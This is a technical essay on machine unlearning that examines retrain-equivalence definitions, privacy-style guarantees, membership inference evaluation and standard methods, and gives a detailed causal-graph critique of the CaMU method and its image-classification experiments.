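# Causal analysis of machine unlearning: separating the effects of forgotten and retained training data

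## The unlearning problem and the causal ideas used to analyse it

Machine unlearning alters a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if some of its training data had never been used. The usual legal motive is the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets a person require an organisation to erase data about them. Erasing a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it, and developers cannot simply subtract the record's effect afterwards. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, training proceeds in many small updates that each build on the previous ones, so a single example affects every update that follows it. Besides protecting privacy, developers also want to undo the harm done by mislabelled or outdated examples.

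Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted examples always works, but for a large model it costs too much to repeat for every request. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of over $100 million for training GPT-4. Most research on unlearning is therefore about finding cheaper procedures whose results come close to those of retraining.

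The *forget set*, F, contains the training examples whose effect should be removed, and the *retain set*, R, contains the rest. The *original model* is trained on both sets, and the *retrained model* is trained from scratch on R alone. On the standard view, known as *retrain equivalence*, unlearning succeeds when the resulting model behaves like the retrained model.

### Forgetting one black cat

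*CaMU* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a causal graph of forgotten and retained data, illustrates the difficulty with a small example. An image classifier is trained on pictures of ginger cats, grey cats and a black cat. It must then forget the black cat and retain the others. What should it do afterwards with a picture of the black cat?

A classifier that has unlearned its pictures of black cats should probably still label a black cat "cat". A classifier trained only on ginger and grey cats will have learned ears, whiskers and general shape, and will recognise many black cats from those. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that retrain equivalence requires removing only the additional knowledge that the model gained from having the forget set F in its training data. The paper would keep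 the word "unlearning" for the different task of removing a whole concept, such as cats. If someone had labelled one cat picture "chair", however, the original model might well reproduce that label, and a model trained without the picture would not. The standard measure of this difference is the example's *memorization score*, which is the chance that a model trained with the example gives its label, minus the chance that a model trained without it does. The cat labelled "chair" has a high score, while an ordinary black cat in a data set full of cats has a low one.

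An unlearning procedure can fail in two ways. *Under-removal* leaves some of the effect of F in the model, so the classifier might stay unusually confident about that one photograph. *Over-removal* also removes some of the effect of R, so the classifier gets worse at recognising other cats. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls these under-unlearning and over-unlearning. It notes that both can happen in the same model at once, because it defines the first on the forgotten examples and the second on the retained ones.

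That division misses a case. Suppose the classifier still identifies every ginger and grey cat correctly but fails on the black cat far more often than a retrained model would. Its performance on the retained examples hasn't dropped, but it has lost what the ginger and grey cats taught it about black cats. Over-removal, as used here, means losing the effect of the retained data R on any example, including those in the forgotten data F.

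### What counts as success

Write A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning procedure. The original model is A(F ∪ R) and the retrained model is A(R). *Exact unlearning* means

```
U(A(F ∪ R), F, R)   has the same probability distribution as   A(R)
```

Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of unlearning requires that training on all the data and then unlearning the forgotten data F produce each possible model with the same probability as training on the retained data R alone.

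Approximate methods need a weaker standard, and researchers borrowed one from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data may affect a published result. An unlearning procedure satisfies *(ε, δ)-unlearning* if, for every set M of possible models,

```
Pr[unlearned model ∈ M]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ M] + δ
Pr[retrained model ∈ M]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[unlearned model ∈ M] + δ
```

Approximate unlearning requires that no kind of model be much more likely to result from unlearning than from retraining without the forgotten data, or the reverse. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning.

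*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), the report on a public competition, explains how to read ε as a limit on detection. Suppose an examiner must say whether a single model came from unlearning or from retraining, and may raise a false alarm only 1% of the time. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, she can catch at most about 1.1% of the unlearned models, which is hardly better than guessing. With ε = 5, she might catch more than 99% of them, so a guarantee with a large ε offers little protection.

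Published versions of the definition differ. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) requires the condition to hold for every data set and every sequence of updates, whereas the competition organisers fixed one data set and one forget set. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) allows the comparison model to come from some other procedure, provided that procedure uses only R. This version protects against under-removal but not over-removal. A method that replaces the model with a blank one would pass with ε = 0, because a blank model does not depend on F. Evaluators therefore have to check separately that the resulting model is useful.

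Comparing distributions of models makes more sense than comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model, because training is partly random. The starting values of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so two runs on identical data give different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that two runs on different data can also give the same parameters. Hayes and colleagues add that one can rearrange the units inside a neural network without changing what it computes, so two networks may have very different parameters and behave identically. The distance between two sets of parameters therefore shows very little about which data went into them. Comparing distributions instead means measuring how often a procedure yields models of a given kind, which requires many runs.

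*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reports two objections to retrain equivalence. The first is a theoretical result by Thudi and co-workers that training on two data sets with no example in common can lead to arbitrarily similar parameters. The second is an argument by Goel and co-workers that retraining does not provide a fixed standard, because changing the training settings changes the distribution of retrained models. The second objection seems more serious in practice, because retrain equivalence is well defined only for a fixed training procedure A.

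### What experimenters measure

Nobody can check the inequalities above for every set M, so experimenters fall back on two kinds of test.

The simpler kind is accuracy. One measures how often the unlearned model is right on F, on R and on fresh test data, and compares each figure with the retrained model's. In the competition, where the task was to remove some people's face pictures from a model that predicts age, the score was

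```
forgetting quality × (accuracy on R, unlearned ÷ retrained)
                   × (test accuracy, unlearned ÷ retrained)
```

and an entry could use only about a fifth of the time that retraining takes. The two ratios penalise over-removal where it shows on R or on new data. Matching accuracies are weak evidence of success, though. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, point out that two models can have nearly the same accuracy while treating individual examples quite differently.

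The other kind of test is the *membership inference attack*, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues describe the unlearning version as a game. A challenger trains a model, makes it unlearn F, and tosses a coin. Depending on the toss, the attacker receives either an example from F or one that was never in the training data, and must say which. If unlearning has worked, the attacker can do no better than guess.

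However, a failed attack proves little, because the attack may have been a poor one. Many papers use a single decision rule for all examples. Hayes and colleagues built a separate rule for each example, using models that had unlearned it and models trained without it. This stronger attack showed that existing methods give less privacy than weaker attacks had suggested. The study also found that, for two leading methods, more than half of the examples that nobody had asked to remove became easier to identify as training data after unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues targeted examples they expected to be vulnerable. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, where guessing would catch 1% of unlearned examples, their attack on a method based on gradient ascent (described below) caught at least 20% of the unlearned pictures in two standard image collections. For short word sequences in a language model, the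 figure reached 54%.

A successful membership inference attack can show that the unlearned and retrained models differ without showing whether the cause is a residue of F or a loss of what R contributed. Kurmanji and colleagues explain that an unusually high error on a deleted example can reveal the deletion, just as an unusually low error can. For privacy, they therefore want the error on F to be only as high as the retrained model's. For removing a bias, they want it as high as possible, which is a different goal from retrain equivalence.

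### The standard methods

Five methods come up again and again in the causal literature.

- *Fine-tuning on R* continues to train the original model on the retain set alone, in the hope that the effect of F will fade.
- *Gradient ascent* runs the usual training step backwards on F, changing the parameters so that the model's loss on those examples goes up.
- *NPO*, introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), also makes the forget set less likely, but pushes less hard the further its probability has already fallen.
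- *SCRUB*, by Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to agree with the original on R and to disagree with it on F.
- *SISA*, by Bourtoule and colleagues, splits the training data into separate shards from the outset, trains one model per shard and combines their answers, so that a deletion means retraining only the shard concerned.

NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent but scales it down as the model becomes less likely to give the forget-set answer. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant that the user picks. Its step is the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r = 1 and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With β = 1, the multiplier is down to 0.18 by the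 time the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. Gradient ascent doesn't scale down its steps in this way, and can go on until the model is useless for everything.

Only SISA, of the five, achieves exact unlearning, and only relative to its own sharded training method. On a demanding image task with 39 deletion requests, Bourtoule and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.36 times over retraining, but accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points.

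Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried to measure how far the methods that use less compute fall short. They divided a pool of candidate examples into batches, trained on a random half of the batches, unlearned that half, and then used the resulting model to guess which batches had been in training. The more often the guesses are right, the larger ε must be. The audit gave large lower bounds on ε for fine-tuning on R, for gradient ascent, and for a method that alternates ascent on F with descent on R. Among methods without a formal guarantee, the bounds frequently exceeded 50 or 60, and with ε that large the inequality rules out practically nothing. Methods with a proven guarantee had very small bounds. The auditor in these experiments knew the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples, which is more than a real attacker would usually know, and a small lower bound does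 not show that the true ε is small. Still, the gap between the two groups is too large for details of the set-up to explain.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

The papers in the following sections try to explain these failures with causal models. A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with a rule that determines the value of each one from its direct causes and some random noise. One usually draws it as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no cycles. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) uses the example of a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. An applicant's location and workplace determine the commuting distance, and the bank's model computes a risk score from that distance and other inputs.

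An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other rules unchanged. Under do(location = city centre), the commuting distance changes but the workplace does not. Selecting the applicants who already live in the centre is not equivalent, since they may differ from the rest in other respects.

A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different, such as the risk score that an applicant from a suburb would have received if she had lived in the centre. Computing that score means inferring from the facts what is specific to her, changing her location, and then recomputing everything that depends on it.

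Commuting distance is a *mediator* here, a variable through which location affects the score. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Profession might be a confounder if it influences both where people live and what they earn. Moving house would then not change a person's income, however strongly address and income are correlated in the bank's records.

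*Back-door adjustment* is a way of computing the effect of an intervention from observed data when the confounders are known. One looks at each value z of the confounder separately and then averages, weighting each value by how common it is in the whole population:

```
P(Y | do(X = x))  =  Σ_z  P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)
```

In an invented example, 5% of salaried applicants in the city centre default, as do 15% of freelancers there. Four-fifths of the applicants in the centre are salaried, so the observed default rate there is 7%. In the whole population the two groups are equally large. If type of work is the only confounder, moving everybody to the centre would give a default rate of 10%.

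### Training as a causal graph

The simplest causal graph of training has four nodes.

```
F ──┐
    ├──►  parameters  ──►  outputs
R ──┘
```

The forgotten data F and the retained data R both cause the parameters, and the parameters cause the outputs. The parameters are a mediator, and F affects the outputs only through them. Random noise (the starting values, the order of examples) also affects the parameters. F and R both contain cats, but the graph has no arrow between them because the person who runs the training can leave out either set without changing the other. Some papers draw the graph differently, and the CaMU graph has arrows between F and R.

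Now consider what happens in retraining. Somebody sets the training data to R, from outside, and lets the training procedure run. That is an intervention, do(training data = R), and the distribution of retrained models is by definition the distribution of parameters under it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explain, Then Forget*, say so explicitly for systems that recommend products. They write retraining as do(H := H_r), where H is the history of what users clicked or bought and H_r is the part of it that remains after a deletion. (Their use of one causal term is unusual. They call the paths from H to the output through user and item representations "back-door" paths. In the standard sense a back-door path begins with an arrow pointing into the variable one intervenes on. These begin with an arrow pointing out of it, so they are ordinary mediated paths, and there is nothing to adjust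 for.)

The statistical criterion therefore has a causal target, because the retrained model in the (ε, δ) inequalities is the outcome of an intervention. The memorization score is also a causal effect, the difference between the outcomes of two interventions on the training data. The distinction between interventions and counterfactuals applies here too. Retraining with fresh randomness shows what tends to happen without F, while retraining from the same starting values with the same order of examples comes closer to showing what would have happened in a particular run. Sarmasarkar and colleagues hold both the starting values and the order fixed.

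Approximate methods such as gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB instead start from parameters that F has already helped to shape, and change those parameters directly. In the graph, this is an intervention on the middle node, meant to reproduce the result of an intervention further upstream. Zhang and colleagues' method intervenes further downstream, adjusting the final ranking scores and leaving the parameters unchanged. They describe it as causally motivated rather than formally identified, meaning that they have not proved that it recovers the effect of the upstream intervention. For any proposed method, it is useful to ask which variable it actually sets and which intervention it is supposed to reproduce.

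If retraining already defines the target, and statistical methods alone can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, it is unclear what an explicit causal model adds. It might predict the result of retraining without the need to retrain. It might show the route by which the effect of F survives, or why removing that effect damages the effect of R. Or it might only redescribe a procedure that could have been justified without it. This has to be determined separately for each proposal.

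### Four ways to train a cat classifier

In a small example with invented numbers, F contains several pictures of the black cat, and R contains the pictures of the ginger and grey cats along with everything else. The four possible training sets are neither, F only, R only, and both. Suppose we train many models on each and record how often they label a picture of a black cat correctly.

| | Without R | With R |
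|---|---|---|
| **Without F** | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **With F** | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The original model is in the bottom right cell at 0.90, and the retrained model is above it at 0.70. The effect of F is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 when R is present and 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 when R is absent. The same pictures have a much smaller effect when the model has other cats to learn from. The difference between the two effects, 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30, is the *interaction* between F and R.

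An interaction of this kind means that one cannot divide the model's ability into a part due to F and a part due to R. Taken alone, F adds 0.50 to the starting value of 0.10, and R alone adds 0.60. Together they ought to give 1.20, which is no probability at all. The actual figure is 0.90 because the two sets partly teach the same thing, and the model can learn it only once. Retrain equivalence settles who gets the credit for this overlap. It goes to R, since R would have taught it anyway. (The size of an interaction depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, which many membership inference attacks use, it comes to about −1.25 here. With other numbers it could vanish on one scale and not on the other.)

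Correct unlearning therefore ends at 0.70. A method that stops at 0.85 leaves three-quarters of the effect of F in place. A method that drives the model down to 0.10 appears to have forgotten black cats most thoroughly, but it has also destroyed what the model learned about them from R. A subtler mistake is to estimate the effect of F by training on F alone, find 0.50, and subtract it from 0.90. The result, 0.40, is 0.30 too low, and this error is exactly the interaction between F and R.

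An accuracy of 0.70 on black cats is necessary but not sufficient. An unlearning method could reach it by making the classifier worse at recognising cats in general, which would also reduce its accuracy on ginger and grey cats.

The example also suggests why unlearning is difficult for a method that uses only the original model and F. Suppose a second retain set has no cats, and training on it alone gives 0.10 while training on it together with F still gives 0.90. The two original models look alike on black cats and the request to forget F is the same, but the right answers are 0.70 for the first retain set and 0.10 for the second. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves a theorem about this kind of situation. It considers several data sets that lead to nearly the same distribution of original models, but whose retrained models fall into clearly separate groups after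 the same F is deleted. A procedure without access to R has to give nearly the same distribution of answers in every case, so it cannot match all the groups. The paper concludes that such a procedure cannot in general combine a small ε with a useful model. The correct result of removing F depends on what the model would have learned from R alone, and the original model need not contain that information.

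## CaMU: a causal graph of forgotten and retained data

CaMU's causal graph takes its layout from work on the opposite problem, keeping a neural network from forgetting. In *class-incremental learning*, a classifier receives new classes in successive batches and must keep recognising the old ones after the old training data are no longer available. *Distilling Causal Effect of Data in Class-Incremental Learning* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that learns dogs and zebras first, then hares and robins. Stripes don't help to tell a hare from a robin, so the later training overwrites the stripe feature and the network stops recognising zebras.

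### Forgetting as a lost causal effect

Hu and colleagues draw an acyclic graph of one such training step. D is the old data and I the new images. X is the *representation* of an image, meaning the features that the new model extracts from it before the final layer turns them into a label, and Y is the predicted label. A further node, X_o, holds the features that the old model would extract from the same new images. It has two causes, because D trained the old model and I supplies the images. The effect of the old data on the new model's predictions is

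```
P(Y = y | do(D = d))  −  P(Y = y | do(D = nothing))
```

No arrow in the graph points into D, so setting D is equivalent to observing it, and its effect can be calculated from ordinary conditional probabilities. Every path from D to Y is blocked by a *collider*, a variable such as X_o that two arrows on the path both point into. The effect of D on Y is therefore zero, and Hu and colleagues equate forgetting with this zero effect. The known remedies open a path again. Replay mixes a few stored old examples into the new images, which adds an arrow D → I. Distillation trains the new model to imitate the old one, which adds an arrow from the old features or labels to the new ones.

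The zero depends on leaving an arrow out of the graph. The new model starts from the old model's parameters, which were shaped by D. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this influence but neglect it because, they argue, it decays exponentially towards zero during training. If that were generally true, fine-tuning on R would unlearn F perfectly and no other method would be needed. But in CaMU's own experiments, a digit classifier fine-tuned on retained images still recognised 85% of the test images of the digit it had to forget.

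Hu and colleagues also base a method on the collider. They explain colliders with the example of a student whose grades depend on intelligence and effort. These may be unrelated, but if we know that she has good grades and isn't clever, we can infer that she works hard. Similarly, once we know the old features of a new image, the old data and the new images become statistically dependent. The method uses this dependence by finding, for each new image, the other new images whose features in the old network are most similar, and averaging the new model's predictions over them. Combined with a correction for bias towards the newest classes, and without storing any old images, it raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 59.1% on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes.

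The gain is large, but the derivation treats a statistical dependence as a causal influence. Learning about a student's intelligence doesn't change how hard she works, and the old data likewise have no effect on which new images arrive. D does affect the new model, but only because the old network was trained on D and selects the neighbours that shape the new parameters. The same confusion between statistical dependence and causal influence arises in CaMU.

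### The graphs before and after unlearning

Shen and colleagues published CaMU in January 2024 and presented it at a data-mining conference that April. CaMU has to remove the effect of F and keep the effect of R, whereas Hu and colleagues wanted to restore the effect of old data. Shen and colleagues call their work the first causal interpretation of unlearning in deep models. Cao, Yu and colleagues had already used the phrase "causal unlearning" in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (2018), but for a different task, finding the polluted examples in a training set.

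CaMU uses one causal graph for the original model and one for the model after unlearning. The nodes are the forgotten data F, the retained data R, the representation E and the output Y.

| Arrow | What it stands for in CaMU | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| F → E | features that the model draws from F | removed |
| F → Y | direct effect of F on the output | removed |
| R → E | features that the model draws from R | kept |
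| R → Y | direct effect of R on the output | kept |
| E → Y | the step from features to output | kept |
| F → R and R → F | information that F and R share | removed |

The second graph also describes the retrained model, because that model was trained without F. Unlearning then means turning the first graph into the second.

Neither graph has a node for the parameters, so the meaning of F is ambiguous. Hu and colleagues separate the data that trained a network (D) from the images fed into it (I), whereas CaMU uses F for both. F has no effect on a retrained model as training data, but it still has one as input, because the retrained model will compute features and a label for the black cat if shown it. The direct arrow F → Y makes sense only for training data, which shape the final layer as well as the earlier ones. An input image affects an ordinary classifier's final layer only through its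 features. Yet the quantities that CaMU optimises, such as the distribution of E given F, concern F as input.

### The two arrows between F and R

Shen and colleagues trace both kinds of failure to the link between F and R. In their account, conventional methods try to cut only F → E and F → Y. Because F and R share information, this also damages the paths F → R → E and F → R → Y, and the model loses part of what it learned from R (over-removal). If a method instead protects R, information about F may survive through R → F (under-removal).

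Neither conclusion follows from the graph. Causal theory formalizes cutting a single arrow as an *edge intervention*, which changes a cause's value for that arrow only. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) discusses HIV drugs, which act on the virus chemically but also differ in how faithfully patients take them. One can ask what a drug's chemistry would achieve if adherence stayed at some reference level. Cutting F → E and F → Y in this way leaves F → R → E intact, so F still influences the model through R, which is under-removal. It also severs R → F → E and R → F → Y, so R loses any influence it had through F, which is over-removal. Read literally, the graph does imply both failures, but Shen and colleagues attribute each to the wrong arrow.

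A more serious problem is that neither arrow corresponds to anything in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains that a causal model predicts the effects of interventions and determines whether counterfactual claims are true. The arrow F → R therefore implies that the pictures of grey cats would have been different if the black cat had not been in the data set, but they would have been identical. If the arrow were real, retraining would itself cause over-removal, because setting F to nothing would change R. But Shen and colleagues, like nearly everyone else, use retraining as the standard for success.

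An arrow from F to R would be right in some cases, for example if somebody had made one of the grey cats by recolouring the black one. The arrow would point only that way, and deleting the black cat afterwards would not change the grey copy.

Because arrows run in both directions between F and R, they also form a cycle. In a structural causal model, each variable is computed from its causes, starting with variables that have none, so neither F nor R can be computed first. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) lists other things that depend on having no cycles, including the usual rules for determining from a graph which variables are independent. Researchers have built causal models for some systems with cycles, such as a thermostat that measures the temperature and changes it by controlling a heater. Those models need equations that still have a solution after an intervention,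 and CaMU gives no equations for F and R. For physical systems, Kalinin treats a loop at a single instant as a sign that the model omits time. Adding time wouldn't justify CaMU's loop, because both data sets are complete before training begins and neither responds to the other. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem in their graph for recommendation systems by putting the whole click history into a single node.

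F and R do depend on each other in one trivial way. CaMU defines R as the training data minus F, so moving a picture into F removes it from R. Kalinin would class this as a definitional identity, which has no causal direction until someone decides which quantity to treat as defined. Shen and colleagues can't mean this link, since it holds even when F and R share no concept.

### Redrawing the link as a common cause

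Read charitably, the two arrows are shorthand for shared information, which is how Shen and colleagues describe them. In causal graphs, the standard symbol for two variables that share information because of a hidden common cause is a single two-headed arrow, F ↔ R. *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (2013) allows both two-headed arrows and cycles in its graphs, using two-headed arrows for hidden common causes and cycles for feedback.

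Here the common cause would be the concepts behind the pictures. Cats have whiskers, and this fact shaped the photographs in F and those in R alike. With the parameters back in, and with training data separated from input, the graph becomes

```
             ┌──► F ──┐
concepts  ───┤        ├──► parameters ──► E ──► Y
             └──► R ──┘                   ▲

│
                                    input picture
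```

The parameters also affect Y directly, through the final layer. Under this graph, deleting F now leaves R unchanged, as it should, and retraining does not harm R.

Part of CaMU's explanation of over-removal still holds. F and R both affect the parameters, and an approximate method changes the parameters directly. If the same parameters detect whiskers in black cats and in grey ones, a change that removes the effect of F will probably remove some of the effect of R too. Shared concepts make this more likely, but they aren't necessary. Two sets of examples can interfere with each other merely because one network has to store both, as when training on hares and robins made Hu and colleagues' network forget zebras. The new graph differs from CaMU on this point, because CaMU treats a set of cat pictures and a set of dog pictures as independent, with no need to disentangle them.

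The explanation of under-removal is weaker. Protecting R preserves an ability to recognise black cats, but the retrained model also has that ability, so correct unlearning should keep it. Under-removal is the failure to remove what F added beyond that ability, and shared concepts alone don't explain why protecting R would preserve this addition.

How a method protects R can give such a reason. Training on R with its true labels reinforces what the model learns from R. Training the model to imitate the *original* model on R can also preserve the effect of F, because the original model learned from F as well, and its features for a grey cat may depend partly on the black one. The effect then survives along a path that the redrawn graph does contain, from F through the original parameters to the features of retained pictures. This remaining effect may be too small to matter when F is a single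 photograph, but it could well be larger when F is a tenth of the training data, as in some of CaMU's experiments.

One of CaMU's stated aims also no longer applies if the link between the sets is a common cause. Its second graph requires removing F → R and R → F, which Shen and colleagues call disentangling the two sets. No training procedure, including retraining, can remove a common cause, since black cats and grey cats will both still have whiskers. Mazhar and Galhotra note in their own causal framework that an association that comes only from a shared cause is not part of a causal effect. Unlearning therefore has nothing to undo here. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) uses no arrows between the sets. It separates the retained examples that correlate with F, and so are more sensitive to forgetting, from the less related rest. Later work on image models addresses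 the separate question of whether shared concepts also act as confounders in the technical sense.

### The algorithm and its losses

CaMU starts from the original model and a set of triples, one for each example in F. Suppose the forget example is the black cat and the collection has ten classes. CaMU picks a retained picture at random, say a truck, and adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each pixel value, so the noise is on about the same scale as the picture. It then gives the noisy truck a random label from the nine classes other than "cat", say "frog". Shen and colleagues call this labeled noisy picture the counterfactual sample. The triple consists of the black cat, the clean truck and the counterfactual sample.

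The label excludes only the forget example's own class, so it will sometimes be correct for the retained picture. With ten classes of equal size, this happens about one time in ten, the same rate as random guessing.

Write x_f for the forgotten picture and x_r for the retained one. Let g_o be the original model and g_u the model undergoing unlearning, with e_o and e_u for the features that each extracts. Averaged over the triples, the two losses are

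```
L_KL  =  KL( e_u(x_f), e_u(x_r + noise) )  +  KL( e_u(x_r), e_o(x_r) )

L_CE  =  CE( g_u(x_f), random label )      +  CE( g_u(x_r), true label of x_r )
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the model assigns the target label a low probability. In each training round, CaMU updates the model to reduce the first loss and then the second.

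The first term of L_KL pulls the features of the black cat towards those of the noisy truck, and the second keeps the features of the clean truck as they were in the original model. The first term of L_CE trains the model to classify the black cat as a frog, and the second trains it to keep classifying the truck as a truck. Each forgotten image is paired with only one retained image, so the amount of computation in a run depends mainly on the size of F.

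Some of these terms can conflict. If the model can still recognize the truck despite the noise, the first term of L_KL gives the black cat truck-like features, from which the final layer should produce "truck", while L_CE trains the model to output "frog". The conflict's strength depends on how much of the picture the noise destroys. The term that holds the retained features in place can also preserve an effect of F, since it copies the original model rather than a retrained one.

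Shen and colleagues derive the losses by splitting the distribution of outputs given F into two steps, from F to the features and from the features to the output:

```
P(Y | F)  =  Σ_E  P(Y | F, E) · P(E | F)
```

CaMU does the same for R and for the counterfactual samples, then matches each step separately. This uses the law of total probability, which holds for any variables, regardless of their causal relations. The paper never uses a do-operator. Hu and colleagues do define the effect of old data as a difference between two interventions, although their graph then makes that effect zero by assumption. CaMU changes the parameters through ordinary training, and no step in the derivation connects that change to the intervention of training on R alone. SCRUB, which pairs agreement on R with disagreement on F, shows that one could also reach much the same losses without a graph.

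### Counterfactual samples and wrong labels

Shen and colleagues say that their counterfactual data simulate a world in which the model had never seen F. In that world the training set would have been R, with no noisy trucks labelled "frog". To compute a counterfactual in the structural sense, one would repeat the same training run without the black cat and see how the resulting model classifies its picture. CaMU's sample depends on the black cat only in that it can't have the cat's label. "Noisy relabelled sample" would be a better name, and the method doesn't depend on the sample being counterfactual.

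The samples are also supposed to break the link between F and R. Shen and colleagues write, "Once F* is established, F and R* become independent," where F* is the set of counterfactual samples and R* is the set of retained pictures in the triples. They give no derivation, and it is hard to see how there could be one. Each sample takes its picture from R* and its forbidden label from F, which makes F* a common effect of the two, and creating a common effect of two things doesn't make them independent. The claim is partly true, because CaMU draws the retained picture at random, without using the forgotten one, so the two choices within a triple are independent. But that independence comes from the draw and exists before any noise is added. It also doesn't help with the problem CaMU is meant to solve, because a black cat paired at random with a truck still has whiskers, like the grey cats in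 R.

The random labels cause a more practical difficulty. The term that trains the model to call the black cat a frog is smallest when the model mislabels every picture in F. This matches retraining when a whole class is deleted, since a model that has never been trained on the class "cat" won't use that label, but not when F is a random selection from all classes. In CaMU's experiments with a random tenth of the data deleted, the retrained models labelled between 55% and 99% of the forgotten pictures correctly, depending on the dataset. Minimising the term would push accuracy on F far below that, and the errors would make the deleted pictures stand out. Shen and colleagues warn of this danger, which they call the "Streisand effect". But their unlearned models still labelled most of the randomly deleted pictures correctly, so either the other terms outweighed this one or training stopped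 long before it reached its minimum.

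## What CaMU's experiments show

Shen and colleagues tested CaMU on four standard image collections. Digit (handwritten digits) and Fashion (items of clothing) each have 60,000 small greyscale training pictures, which a small convolutional network learned to classify. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 colour training pictures, in ten and a hundred classes respectively, and for these they used ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network. They deleted either a random 10% of the training pictures or all of class 0, and averaged the results over five random seeds. They also tested random deletions of 15% and 20% and the removal of classes 1 and 2, and report those results in an appendix.

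The two tasks differ in how much F and R have in common. A random deletion takes pictures from every class, so R still teaches nearly everything that F taught. If CaMU's graph is right, disentangling the two sets should matter most here. Deleting class 0 leaves no picture of that class in R, so the sets overlap much less. (They still overlap somewhat. Class 0 in Fashion is T-shirts, and R still contains shirts and pullovers.)

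The correct result differs too: the retrained model scores 0% on a deleted class but still classifies most randomly deleted pictures correctly.

The comparison includes retraining, SCRUB, SISA and four other methods. NGrad combines ordinary training on R with gradient ascent on F. T-S trains the model to imitate two "teacher" networks, and Boundary moves the classifier's decision boundaries. Unroll records the gradients from F during a short extra round of training and uses them to reverse F's effect on the model.

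### Removing a whole class

CaMU reduced accuracy on the deleted class to 0% in all four datasets. On the remaining classes of CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 87.16%, compared with 87.01% for retraining. The difference is too small to be meaningful, since *Label-Agnostic Forgetting* (2024), a later paper from the same group, reports the same average accuracy for retraining with a standard deviation of 0.64 points.

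On CIFAR-100, CaMU had 56.52% accuracy on the remaining classes, compared with 61.08% for the retrained model. According to the paper's text, CaMU always has the highest accuracy on the remaining classes, but the paper's table lists 59.46% for T-S. CaMU was arguably still better there, because T-S left 22.40% accuracy on the deleted class.

Reaching 0% accuracy on the forgotten class is also weak evidence of unlearning. Editing the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier so that it never predicts "aeroplane" would achieve this without reducing accuracy on the other nine classes, but everything the network had learned from aeroplanes would still be in its features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports failures of this kind, in which methods pass tests on a model's outputs but fail tests on its internal representation.

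Tests on features also need a retrained model for comparison. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) fits simple classifiers to a network's features to test whether they can still identify the deleted classes. With networks pretrained on a large general image collection, the classifiers identified three deleted CIFAR-10 classes about 97% of the time, even after the networks were retrained without those classes. Shen and colleagues did not compare CaMU's features with a retrained model's, so their class-removal results concern only outputs.

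### Removing random pictures

For random deletions, the model should treat F like pictures it has never seen. Comparing accuracy on F with accuracy on the test set won't work as a check on the CIFAR collections, because the retrained CIFAR-10 model scored 79.91% on F and 87.49% on the test set, although it had trained on neither. Perhaps accuracy on training pictures was measured after random cropping or a similar distortion. R and F presumably went through the same processing, so the accuracy gap between them is a safer measure.

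The table below gives each model's gap, which is its accuracy on R minus its accuracy on F, in percentage points, after a 10% deletion. The original model's gap should be close to zero, because it trained on both sets and F is a random sample. The retrained model has a real gap, because it trained only on R.

| | Retrained | CaMU | NGrad | T-S | Fine-tuning on R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digit** | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 3.69 | 0.12 |
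| **Fashion** | 3.41 | 1.55 | 0.82 | 4.70 | 0.73 |
| **CIFAR-10** | 4.34 | 0.55 | 1.94 | 2.90 | 0.29 |
| **CIFAR-100** | 11.38 | 1.85 | 4.80 | 5.27 | 1.41 |

CaMU's gap between R and F is about an eighth of the retrained model's on CIFAR-10 and about a sixth on CIFAR-100. NGrad's is more than two-fifths of the retrained model's on both. On the two simpler datasets, Shen and colleagues criticize NGrad because its gap is too small, which they take as a sign of failed removal. By that standard CaMU also fails on Digit, where its gap is 0.12 and NGrad's is 0.11.

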